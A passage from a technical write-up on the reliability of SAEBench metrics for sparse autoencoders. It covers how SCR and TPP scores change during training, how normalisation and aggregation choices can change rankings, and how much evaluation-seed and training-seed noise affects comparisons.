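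The check changes N but always gives both widths the same number of latents. A more direct test would remove the same share of each SAE's latents, which means removing four times as many from the 65k SAE as from the 16k SAE. In Chanin's SCR scores, the 65k SAE does better on this test, scoring 0.263 with N = 20, while the 16k SAE scores 0.215 with N = 5. This is only one pair of JumpReLU SAEs, and they may differ in L0, but it would be easy to repeat the calculation for every architecture in SAEBench.

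Even so, using an equal share of each SAE's latents is not obviously fairer. Gender is no more complicated in a wide SAE than in a narrow one, so a wide SAE that needs four times as many latents to represent it has split the concept. A person who inspects latents by hand has to inspect the extra ones too, which makes the same N the right comparison for them. An automated procedure can zero 80 latents as easily as 20, and its users would care more about each SAE's score at its own best N. The two Gemma Scope SAEs score 0.410 and 0.364 at their respective best N, a much smaller gap than at N = 10 or N = 20.

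### SCR and TPP scores during training

Chanin trained the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly along the way. The slopes below give the change in score per billion tokens, from a straight line fitted after the first 100 million:

| Metric and SAE | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
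| TPP, BatchTopK, L0 50 | +0.039 | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| TPP, BatchTopK, L0 100 | +0.016 | +0.048 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, L0 50 | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, L0 100 | +0.019 | +0.054 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, L0 50 | −0.040 | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
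| SCR, BatchTopK, L0 100 | −0.019 | −0.030 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.103 | −0.060 |

TPP improves for all four SAEs up to N = 10 and for three of them at N = 20, then declines for all four from N = 50. SCR declines at every N for both BatchTopK SAEs, but declines consistently for the Matryoshka SAEs only from N = 50. For example, the SCR slope for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 is +0.005 at N = 10 and −0.066 at N = 500.

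At N = 10, the steeper BatchTopK slope amounts to a fall of about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens. For comparison, the two Gemma Scope SAEs score 0.174 and 0.287 on the same metric. Each of the four SAEs has only one training run, but Chanin saw the same general pattern in shorter, noisier runs of other Matryoshka SAEs, with three seeds per setting.

A score that falls during training is suspect because training should make an SAE better. On the same four SAEs, reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, autointerp and the RAVEL disentanglement score all improved during training. Someone who used SCR to decide when to stop training would stop too early, and SCR could rank a less trained SAE above one trained for longer.

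Chanin goes further and argues that the decline at N = 500 implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes don't establish this because they exclude the untrained SAE and the first 100 million tokens. SCR seems to rise quickly at the start. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced SCR and TPP, reports that an early version of SCR improved on average throughout training at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 latents. The SAEs reached 85% of their final score within the first 20 million tokens, a tenth of the full run. Most of that improvement would fall before Chanin's measurements begin. In Chanin's test at N = 10, an SAE with random weights also scored about zero on both metrics.

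One way to defend a falling score is to argue that the SAE really does get worse at isolating concepts, perhaps because absorption increases during training. If absorption is the cause, Matryoshka SAEs should decline less, and at small N they do. But TPP rises at N = 10 for the same BatchTopK SAEs whose SCR falls, so this defense must also explain why the SAEs get worse at isolating gender and sentiment but not professions and product categories. Perhaps training splits the broadest concepts first. Measuring absorption at the same checkpoints would be a good test, but the audit left that metric out.

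The other defence applies only to large N. Suppose that an SAE spreads "dentist" over hundreds of latents early in training and later concentrates it in ten. Zeroing 500 latents at that later stage would remove about 490 that mainly represent other things, and the probes for architects and attorneys would lose accuracy. TPP would then rise at small N and fall at large N, as it does in the table. If so, the SAE is improving, and TPP at N = 500 is a poor measure of it. The case against SCR at large N is stronger, because it gives better SAEs lower scores on synthetic data with known features.

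Chanin calls N = 10 the canonical setting, while Karvonen and colleagues use N = 20 for their main results. The choice matters slightly for TPP, where one of the four SAEs improves at N = 10 but declines at N = 20. For SCR, both BatchTopK SAEs decline at either setting, so Chanin's objection also applies to the main SAEBench results.

The slopes also suggest that longer training would not help ordinary SAEs catch up with Matryoshka SAEs on SCR at N = 20 and an L0 of 50. In that setting, BatchTopK's score falls by 0.065 per billion tokens while Matryoshka's rises by 0.008, so longer training would widen the Matryoshka lead by about 0.07 per billion tokens. At N = 500, Matryoshka's score falls faster than BatchTopK's, so the same extra training would hurt Matryoshka more.

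## How scores are normalised and combined

Most SAEBench metrics divide a result by a reference value, subtract one result from another, or keep the best of several runs. These steps affect how important a lead seems and sometimes which SAE leads. Combining several metrics into one overall judgement involves more choices, which can easily change which SAE comes out best.

### Normalisation within a metric

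The formula for loss recovered is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the subject model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when the evaluator sets the activation to zero. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and zeroing raises it to 12. An evaluator could also choose a milder reference, such as replacing the activation with its average, which might raise the loss only to 7. Two SAEs would then score as follows:

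| Reference loss | SAE with a loss of 3.1 | SAE with a loss of 3.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.025 |

Because both SAEs share the same reference, their ranking on loss recovered alone stays the same, but the gap between their scores more than doubles. This gives the leading SAE a larger advantage if someone averages the score with other metrics. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports mean squared error next to the normalised scores, so that readers also see the reconstruction error on its original scale.

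The order can change when the SAEs belong to different models. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar score to compare a trained and a randomly initialised Pythia-1B, based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities shift. SAEs on the trained model shifted the predictions more in absolute terms but had the better normalised score. Zeroing an activation has little effect on a model whose predictions are already random, so the reference value for that model is small and even a slight shift is a large fraction of it.

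A small reference value also causes trouble in SCR, the test that zeroes latents to remove a classifier's bias. Its score for each pair of classes is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the evaluator zeroes the latents, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. In this made-up example, bias costs a lot of accuracy on the first task and very little on the second:

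| | Task 1: base 0.60, oracle 0.95 | Task 2: base 0.88, oracle 0.93 | Mean of the two scores | Total gain ÷ total possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE 1 | Reaches 0.70, SCR 0.29 | Reaches 0.91, SCR 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| SAE 2 | Reaches 0.78, SCR 0.51 | Reaches 0.89, SCR 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

SAE 1 has the higher mean score across the two tasks, although SAE 2 restores more accuracy overall. Only 0.05 of accuracy can be restored on task 2, so a difference of 0.02 between the SAEs becomes a difference of 0.40 in SCR. SAEBench tests each classifier on 1,000 texts, and classifying ten of them differently would change the score by 0.20 on task 2 but by only 0.03 on task 1.

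Dividing the total gain by the total possible gain avoids this, but gives the most biased tasks the most weight. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research, divides each improvement by the full theoretical range of the task's metric, which is the same for every task scored by accuracy. It also counts any result below the baseline as zero. Doing that for SCR would be a mistake because it would hide cases where zeroing the latents made the classifier worse.

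TPP uses a difference instead of a ratio. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and let $A_{i,j}$ be its accuracy after the evaluator zeroes the latents selected for class $i$. The score is the average drop on the targeted probes minus the average drop on the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Chanin describes the calculation as the drop on the target minus the drop elsewhere, and the published scores are positive. The formula printed by Karvonen and colleagues has the opposite sign, so it would give the best SAEs the most negative scores.

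Because TPP is a difference between accuracy drops, a large but less specific effect can score higher than a small, specific one. If zeroing one SAE's latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.05 and leaves the other probes unchanged, the score is 0.05. If zeroing another SAE's latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and that of the other probes by 0.20, the score is 0.10. TPP also has a lower ceiling than SCR. A probe that starts at 95% accuracy and falls to chance on a balanced test loses only 0.45, whereas an SCR of 1 is possible in principle on every task.

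RAVEL tests whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the rest alone. It averages its cause and isolation scores, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on cause, 1 on isolation and 0.5 overall. A harmonic mean, which *AxBench* uses for steering, would give that edit zero. However, the average has the advantage of being more stable than either score. When Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times, cause and isolation each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in opposite directions from run to run.

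The unlearning metric keeps only the best of several runs. The evaluator tries two limits on how often a latent may fire on ordinary text, two numbers of latents and four strengths of negative activation, which makes 16 combinations. For each combination $\theta$, $B(\theta)$ is the accuracy on hazardous biology and $M(\theta)$ is the accuracy on unrelated subjects. The result is

$$\min_{\theta:\,M(\theta) > 0.99} B(\theta)$$

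and a lower value means better unlearning. Both tests include only questions that the unmodified model always gets right, so the limit allows it to lose at most 1% of the unrelated questions. A run just over the limit counts for nothing, however well it removes the biology. These are the biology accuracies of two made-up SAEs:

| | Run with unrelated accuracy of 0.995 | Run with unrelated accuracy of 0.985 |
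|---|---|---|
| SAE 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| SAE 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

SAE 2 wins with the limit at 0.99, but lowering it to 0.98 makes SAE 1 win easily. Such jumps may be one reason why Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that unlearning was the SAEBench evaluation most sensitive to an SAE's configuration. They trained four architectures on three language models with 5 million to 500 million tokens, and unlearning scores varied substantially with the amount of data, the architecture and the sparsity.

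### Percentage changes

Researchers who compare a new method with a baseline often report the change as a percentage of the baseline score. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening, which removes correlations from the activations and gives every direction the same variance before the SAE trains on them. For ReLU SAEs, they report these averages over two language models and several widths and sparsity levels:

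| Metric | Standard | Whitened | Difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | −0.026 | −2.64% |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | −0.041 | −5.02% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.757 | 0.812 | +0.054 | +7.15% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.176 | 0.271 | +0.095 | +54.03% |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.021 | 0.098 | +0.078 | +372.00% |

TPP has by far the largest percentage change, at 372% for ReLU SAEs, but SCR improves by more in absolute terms. The percentage is so large mostly because the TPP of ReLU SAEs starts close to zero. TopK SAEs start at 0.141, and whitening raises their TPP by about 8%, which is not statistically significant.

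The percentage for loss recovered misleads in the other direction, by making the change look small. The share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.046, but loss recovered falls by only 2.64%.

Sarawatula and Klindt don't average these percentages across metrics. Averaging them would give an improvement of 85%, with TPP alone contributing 74 points. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), a paper on writing instructions for language models, averages percentage changes over benchmarks and warns that a small baseline score can produce a large relative change.

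### Combining several metrics

Even with sensible scores for each metric, the rule for combining them can determine the winner. Here are made-up scores for three SAEs:

| SAE | Loss recovered | Sparse probing | SCR | Mean score | Average rank | Average rank with four reconstruction metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.643 | 2.00 | **1.50** |
| B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.673 | **1.67** | 1.83 |
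| C | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.42 | **0.697** | 2.33 | 2.67 |

C has the highest mean score, although it comes last on two of the three metrics. SCR varies by 0.22 between the SAEs, while loss recovered varies by 0.04 and sparse probing by 0.03. A plain average weights the metrics equally, but the metric with the widest spread affects the ranking most, so ranking by the mean is close to ranking by SCR. A geometric mean would not fix this, because C's SCR is more than twice A's and no other score differs by nearly as large a factor.

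B wins on average rank because it comes first on sparse probing and second on the other two metrics. Ranks remove the differences in scale, but they treat B's lead of 0.01 over A on sparse probing as equal to C's lead of 0.12 over B on SCR. One compromise is to rescale each metric so that the worst SAE gets 0 and the best gets 1. B still wins, with an average of 0.65 against 0.56 for A, while C, which has the highest mean raw score, comes last with 0.33.

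A wins if reconstruction enters the average as four metrics. SAEBench's software can report several reconstruction metrics, and Chanin counts mean squared error, explained variance, KL divergence and loss recovered as the core ones. If all four put the SAEs in the order A, B, C, then reconstruction accounts for two-thirds of the average rank, even if nobody chose to give it that much weight.

Averaging the four reconstruction metrics into one before combining them with the rest makes B win again. Other overlaps are harder to remove, such as the texts that SCR, TPP and sparse probing share. RAVEL also depends partly on reconstruction, because SAEBench runs the model on the SAE's edited output without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, which it does add back for SCR and TPP.

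Another weakness of average ranks is that they depend on which other SAEs are in the comparison. Suppose the evaluator keeps the original three metrics and adds two poor SAEs, one scoring 0.98, 0.70 and 0.15 and the other 0.975, 0.71 and 0.10. Both are worse than A on every metric, but they beat B on loss recovered and push it from second to fourth on that metric. B's average rank worsens to 2.33 while A's stays at 2.00, so A now wins.

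*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, by Zhang and Hardt, compares this problem to voting, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that combines rankings of three or more candidates into one. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and adding candidates never changes the order of two others, then a single voter determines the overall ranking. A benchmark that met these conditions would rank models by one metric and ignore the rest.

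*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies several voting rules to language benchmarks, including some based on pairwise contests. In the example, B beats every other SAE on two of the three metrics, and it also beats both added SAEs. Pairwise contests therefore keep B in first place, but they don't solve the problem of duplicated metrics. With four reconstruction metrics, A beats B four to two.

### How unstable combined rankings are in practice

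The best-known evidence comes from outside SAE research. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) re-ranked about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, by their average score on each possible selection of four tasks. The 70 selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three. Many of the models were variants of one another and presumably scored close together, which would make the order easier to change.

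Dehghani and colleagues found similar disagreements elsewhere. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, natural images, specialist images and tests of scene structure each had a different winner. On Atari games, researchers usually divide an agent's score by a human's, so the mean depends mostly on a few games where agents score orders of magnitude above humans. The median avoids this problem but ranks the agents differently.

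The choice of tasks can explain a change in ranking that seems to come from the averaging rule. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) reports that humans move from third to first on SuperGLUE when a geometric or harmonic mean replaces the ordinary one. The published scores suggest that this happens because the means cover different tasks. The ordinary mean covers eight tasks, while the other two also include two diagnostic tasks on which humans do much better. On the original eight tasks, the model DeBERTa leads humans with both the ordinary mean (90.3 to 89.8) and the geometric mean (89.9 to 89.1). On all ten tasks, humans lead even with the ordinary mean.

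SAEBench also has eight metrics, so one can run the same test on its main claim that Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of them. There are 70 ways to choose four metrics. Matryoshka wins at least three of the four in 35 of these selections, two in 30, and only one in the other 5. If sparse probing counts as a tie, as the later update to the SAEBench blog post suggests, Matryoshka wins at least three in only 17 selections. The lead is therefore fairly robust if all five wins are real, but much less robust if one of them is doubtful.

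A method's share of wins also depends on how the metrics are grouped. Karvonen and colleagues sort the eight metrics into four capabilities: concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and feature disentanglement. Matryoshka leads on both concept-detection metrics and most of the disentanglement metrics, but not on interpretability or reconstruction, so it wins on five of the eight metrics and two of the four capabilities.

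### Choosing one SAE

Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons for not combining their metrics into a single score: users care about different properties, the metrics have different scales, and some are noisier than others. An evaluator could address the last two by rescaling the metrics and giving noisy ones less weight. Users' differing priorities are the stronger objection, because how much reconstruction someone should give up for better disentanglement can't be determined statistically.

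Most SAE papers from 2025 and 2026 also report each metric separately. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* does this for sparse probing and RAVEL, and Ghosh and colleagues do it for the SAEBench metrics. They compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on a deliberately diverse selection. The diverse selection did better on autointerp in 79% of matched comparisons, but random selection did better on loss recovered, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, so an overall verdict would be hard to interpret.

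*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also reports mixed results. Its method briefly fine-tunes an existing SAE to preserve the model's predictions. For ReLU SAEs, this improves sparse probing and RAVEL but lowers SCR. For TopK SAEs, the changes are smaller and less consistent, with gains on SCR and TPP and losses on RAVEL and unlearning. Whether the fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on which metrics one cares about and, for SCR and RAVEL, on the architecture.

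*CE-Bench* is an exception, since it does combine several quantities into one score. It feeds the model pairs of stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways. The contrastive score $C$ is the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories, and the independence score $I$ is the largest deviation of any latent from its average over all subjects. Both use rescaled activations. The final score is

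$$C + I - 0.25\,S$$

where $S$ is a sparsity term that appears to rise with the number of active latents. The weight of 0.25 came from a search for the best agreement with SAEBench's autointerp scores. Without the sparsity term, the two benchmarks order 70.1% of pairs of SAEs the same way. With a weight of 1 they agree on 75.5%, and with 0.25 on 77.3%.

Fitting the weight to a target makes it less arbitrary, but it also makes the result a prediction of autointerp rather than an independent measure of quality. Part of the improvement may come from favouring a low L0, which autointerp also tends to do. The final agreement is probably somewhat overstated too, because the weight was chosen to maximise it.

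Someone choosing one SAE can avoid a composite score by setting a minimum on one metric and maximising another, as the unlearning metric does. Among the three made-up SAEs, requiring a loss recovered of at least 0.96 and then choosing the highest SCR gives B, while lowering the minimum to 0.95 gives C. The result still depends on an arbitrary minimum, but users can relate that minimum to their purpose. For example, someone who wants to run the model on the SAE's reconstructions might require 0.98 and choose A.

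Comparing the remaining candidates directly is often more informative than using a formula. C scores 0.12 higher than B on SCR, but 0.02 lower on loss recovered and 0.03 lower on probing accuracy. C is probably the better choice for removing gender bias from a classifier, but B is better for finding a single latent that detects a concept.

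## Random seeds and the smallest difference that counts

An evaluator who has settled every choice so far, down to the value of N and the formula for SCR, can still get a different ranking by running everything again. Chance affects an SAE's score in three ways:

- The evaluation seed controls random choices within the test, such as which 1,000 latents autointerp samples.
- The training seed controls the SAE's starting weights, so two training runs with identical settings produce different SAEs.
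- The checkpoint is the point in training at which the evaluator scores the SAE, and scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next.

Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the evaluation seed achieves this, but another seed would have given a different, equally reproducible number.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin measured the effect of the evaluation seed by running each metric five times on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The runs were independent because they shared no stored activations. The SAE was the same in every run, so all the variation in its scores came from reseeding the evaluation.

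| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
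| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores that is statistically significant at the 95% level with one run of each. For TPP at N = 20, the setting used for the main SAEBench results, this difference is larger than the SAE's score.

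For autointerp, Chanin also scored the same 1,000 latents every time, so the only remaining randomness came from the language models that describe and judge them. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. Most of the autointerp noise on this SAE therefore came from the choice of latents, and an evaluator could reduce it by sampling more latents.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose repeated runs of a metric on one SAE have a true standard deviation of σ. If two SAEs are equally good and the evaluator runs the metric once on each, the difference between their scores has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If σ were known, a difference of more than 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

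However, σ has to be estimated from the five runs. The estimate, $s$, is rough, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. Chanin therefore uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

On sae-probes at k = 5, $s$ is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008. A researcher who sees a gap of 0.005 between two SAEs after one run of each shouldn't conclude that either is better. The same goes for a gap of 0.05 on SCR at N = 500, where the threshold is 0.086.

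Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, it is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

which gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. Chanin gives lower rounded figures, 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula. The 1.6 is what one gets by treating σ as known.

Of the two Gemma Scope SAEs in the audit, the 65k SAE leads the 16k one by 0.049 on SCR at N = 500. After one run each, that gap would be well within the noise. With five runs each, and using the noise measured on both SAEs, the threshold for a difference that counts is about 0.044, so the gap just exceeds it. On TPP at N = 20, the 16k SAE leads by 0.024, which is below the threshold of about 0.027 even after five runs each.

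The thresholds separate strong wins from weak ones in the SAEBench ranking. A Matryoshka lead of 30% on an SCR score of 0.263 would be 0.079, more than twice the threshold for N = 20. On sparse probing with one latent, where all architectures have similar scores, a lead of less than 0.035 at a single L0 could be evaluation noise.

The threshold is also meant for one comparison chosen in advance. Seven architectures form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair per metric would exceed the threshold by chance.

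### How far the noise levels carry over to other SAEs

Chanin repeated the experiment on three more SAEs: the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, one for GPT-2 Small and one for Llama-3.1-8B. The RAVEL test works only with Gemma. These are the standard deviations:

| Metric | Gemma, 65k | Gemma, 16k | GPT-2, 32k | Llama, 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.001 | 0.003 | – | – |
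| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The broad pattern holds, with sae-probes and autointerp steady on every SAE. Chanin writes that the noise varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, but for some settings it varies much more. On SCR at N = 500, for example, the threshold would be about 0.03 for the Llama SAE and 0.24 for the GPT-2 one. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the error in that estimate is too small to explain an eightfold difference. For SCR and TPP, researchers should measure the noise on their own SAEs.

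Reseeding is practical. The whole study, with four SAEs, five seeds and six evaluations, took about 40 hours on one H100 GPU, or roughly two hours for each full evaluation of an SAE, and cost $30 in language-model calls.

### Noise compared with the differences between SAEs

A metric's usefulness for ranking depends on how large its reseed noise is relative to the differences between SAEs, so low noise alone isn't enough. The two Gemma Scope SAEs tie at 0.763 on sae-probes with one latent, which has very little noise, but they differ by 0.113, or about 14 standard deviations, on the noisier SCR at N = 10.

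The same ratio that favoured sae-probes over SAEBench's own probing tasks measures this: the spread between the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs from the long training runs, divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints. Chanin removes any smooth trend first, so steady improvement doesn't count as noise. These are the ratios for the audited metrics:

| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
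| Mean squared error and explained variance | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Loss recovered | 8.4 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| Sparse probing, k = 10 | 2.8 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| SCR, N = 50 to 500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL cause and isolation | 0.7–1.0 |

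If four SAEs are evenly spaced and the noise is normally distributed, a single checkpoint puts two neighbours in the wrong order about 29% of the time at a ratio of 1, about 14% at a ratio of 2, and almost never at 5.4. Chanin calls picking a winner from one checkpoint roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or less, which is too pessimistic for most pairs. However, a 14% error rate is still high for a field that builds on small improvements.

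RAVEL disentanglement and autointerp have little reseed noise but only modest ratios, so a threshold based on reseeding alone overstates how well they rank SAEs. SCR at small N has a better ratio than its reseed noise would suggest, because the four SAEs' scores on it are far apart. A high ratio shows only that a metric separates SAEs consistently, and SCR does this even though its score falls during training for some of the SAEs.

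Part of the signal probably comes from differences in sparsity. Two of the SAEs use twice as many latents per token (L0) as the other two, and reconstruction improves with L0, so mean squared error would separate these four SAEs even if BatchTopK and Matryoshka reconstructed equally well at the same L0. Each SAE was trained only once, so the noise in these ratios excludes variation between training seeds.

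### Four similar SAEs with three training seeds each

Researchers usually compare designs that are much more alike. For this case, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 100 and 32k latents. At each training step, a variant draws *n* random widths between 64 and the full width for its nested SAEs. The variants differ only in *n*, which runs from 1 to 4. Each variant was trained with three seeds, and each run had nine usable checkpoints, which gives 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 scores per metric.

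With $x_{v,s,t}$ as the score of variant $v$ with seed $s$ at checkpoint $t$, the variance has three components:

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \mathrm{Var}_v\big(\mathrm{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{mean}_v\big(\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathrm{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t})\big)$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \mathrm{mean}_{v,s}\big(\mathrm{Var}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

The first measures how far apart the variants' averages are, the second how far apart the scores of one variant's seeds are, and the third how much the score varies within one training run. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives its share.

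Even pure noise produces some difference between the variants' averages. In 5,000 simulated panels of independent random scores, the variant share exceeded 0.05 about 21% of the time, 0.10 about 2% of the time, and 0.20 less than once in a thousand. Chanin therefore counts a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric can tell the variants apart. Seven of the 34 metrics pass, and these are some of the results:

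| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | Checkpoint share | Average ρ between seeds | Different winners in three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that are alive | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2 |
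| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 2 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.20 | 3 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | −0.33 | 3 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.33 | 3 |

The other two metrics that pass are explained variance and cosine similarity, which measure nearly the same thing as mean squared error. The seven passing metrics therefore provide about four separate kinds of evidence: live latents, reconstruction, sae-probes and RAVEL.

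RAVEL is the only doubtful case. The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, but the nine checkpoints of one run come from the same SAE and tend to score high or low together. When seeds have a large effect, the variants' averages therefore differ by chance more than the simulation allows for. With three seeds per variant, the expected variant share is about a third of the seed share even if the variants are equally good.

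For sae-probes at k = 1, the expected share is about 0.03, far below the measured 0.27. For RAVEL disentanglement, it is about 0.09, compared with a measured 0.25, and a standard F-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.1. For SCR at N = 20, the expected share is 0.23, above the measured 0.15.

The 0.20 cutoff can also miss a consistent signal. KL divergence has a variant share of only 0.12, yet the same variant ranks first on it with every seed. Its checkpoint share is high and includes any steady improvement during training, because this analysis doesn't remove trends.

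On nine of the 34 metrics, including sparse probing at k = 1, SCR at N = 10 and TPP at N = 10 and 20, each of the three training seeds has a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once could have reported any of three variants as the winner, depending on the seed. But this is only weak evidence that the metrics are bad. If the winner for each seed were chosen at random from the four variants, all three winners would differ with a probability of (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ ≈ 0.38, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics, more than the nine observed. So Chanin treats the nine as an illustration of the low variant shares, not as further proof.

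The variance shares suggest where extra computing time would help. For TPP at N = 20, most of the variance is between checkpoints, so averaging several checkpoints of one run should remove much of it. Averaging checkpoints would barely help sparse probing at k = 1, because 71% of the variance there is between training seeds, and reducing it requires training more SAEs.

The panel is limited to one subject model, and it estimates each variant's seed variance from only three values. The SAEs trained on 300 million tokens, compared with 500 million in SAEBench, and may not have converged. Most of the checkpoints were also saved before the learning rate started to fall, so finished SAEs may fluctuate less. The audit is not fully independent, because Chanin co-authored SAEBench and helped implement its absorption metric. The audit leaves out that metric on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific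 failure.

### Training more seeds or more values of L0

Each SAE in the Matryoshka panel took about three hours to train on an H100, and each of the four longer runs took about 12. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think training language-model SAEs with many seeds often takes too much compute. On synthetic data, where an SAE trains in about 20 minutes, they used five seeds per setting. For most SAEs, the spread across seeds was too small to see on their plots. One likely reason is that their scores average over all 4,096 latents, while sparse probing depends on a few dozen.

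Karvonen and colleagues advise training each design at several L0 values, which also provides a check that takes less compute, because neighbouring values serve as rough repetitions. If two designs were equally good and each L0 were an independent coin flip, a particular design would win at all four SAEBench targets from 20 to 160 one time in 16, and at all six targets one time in 64.

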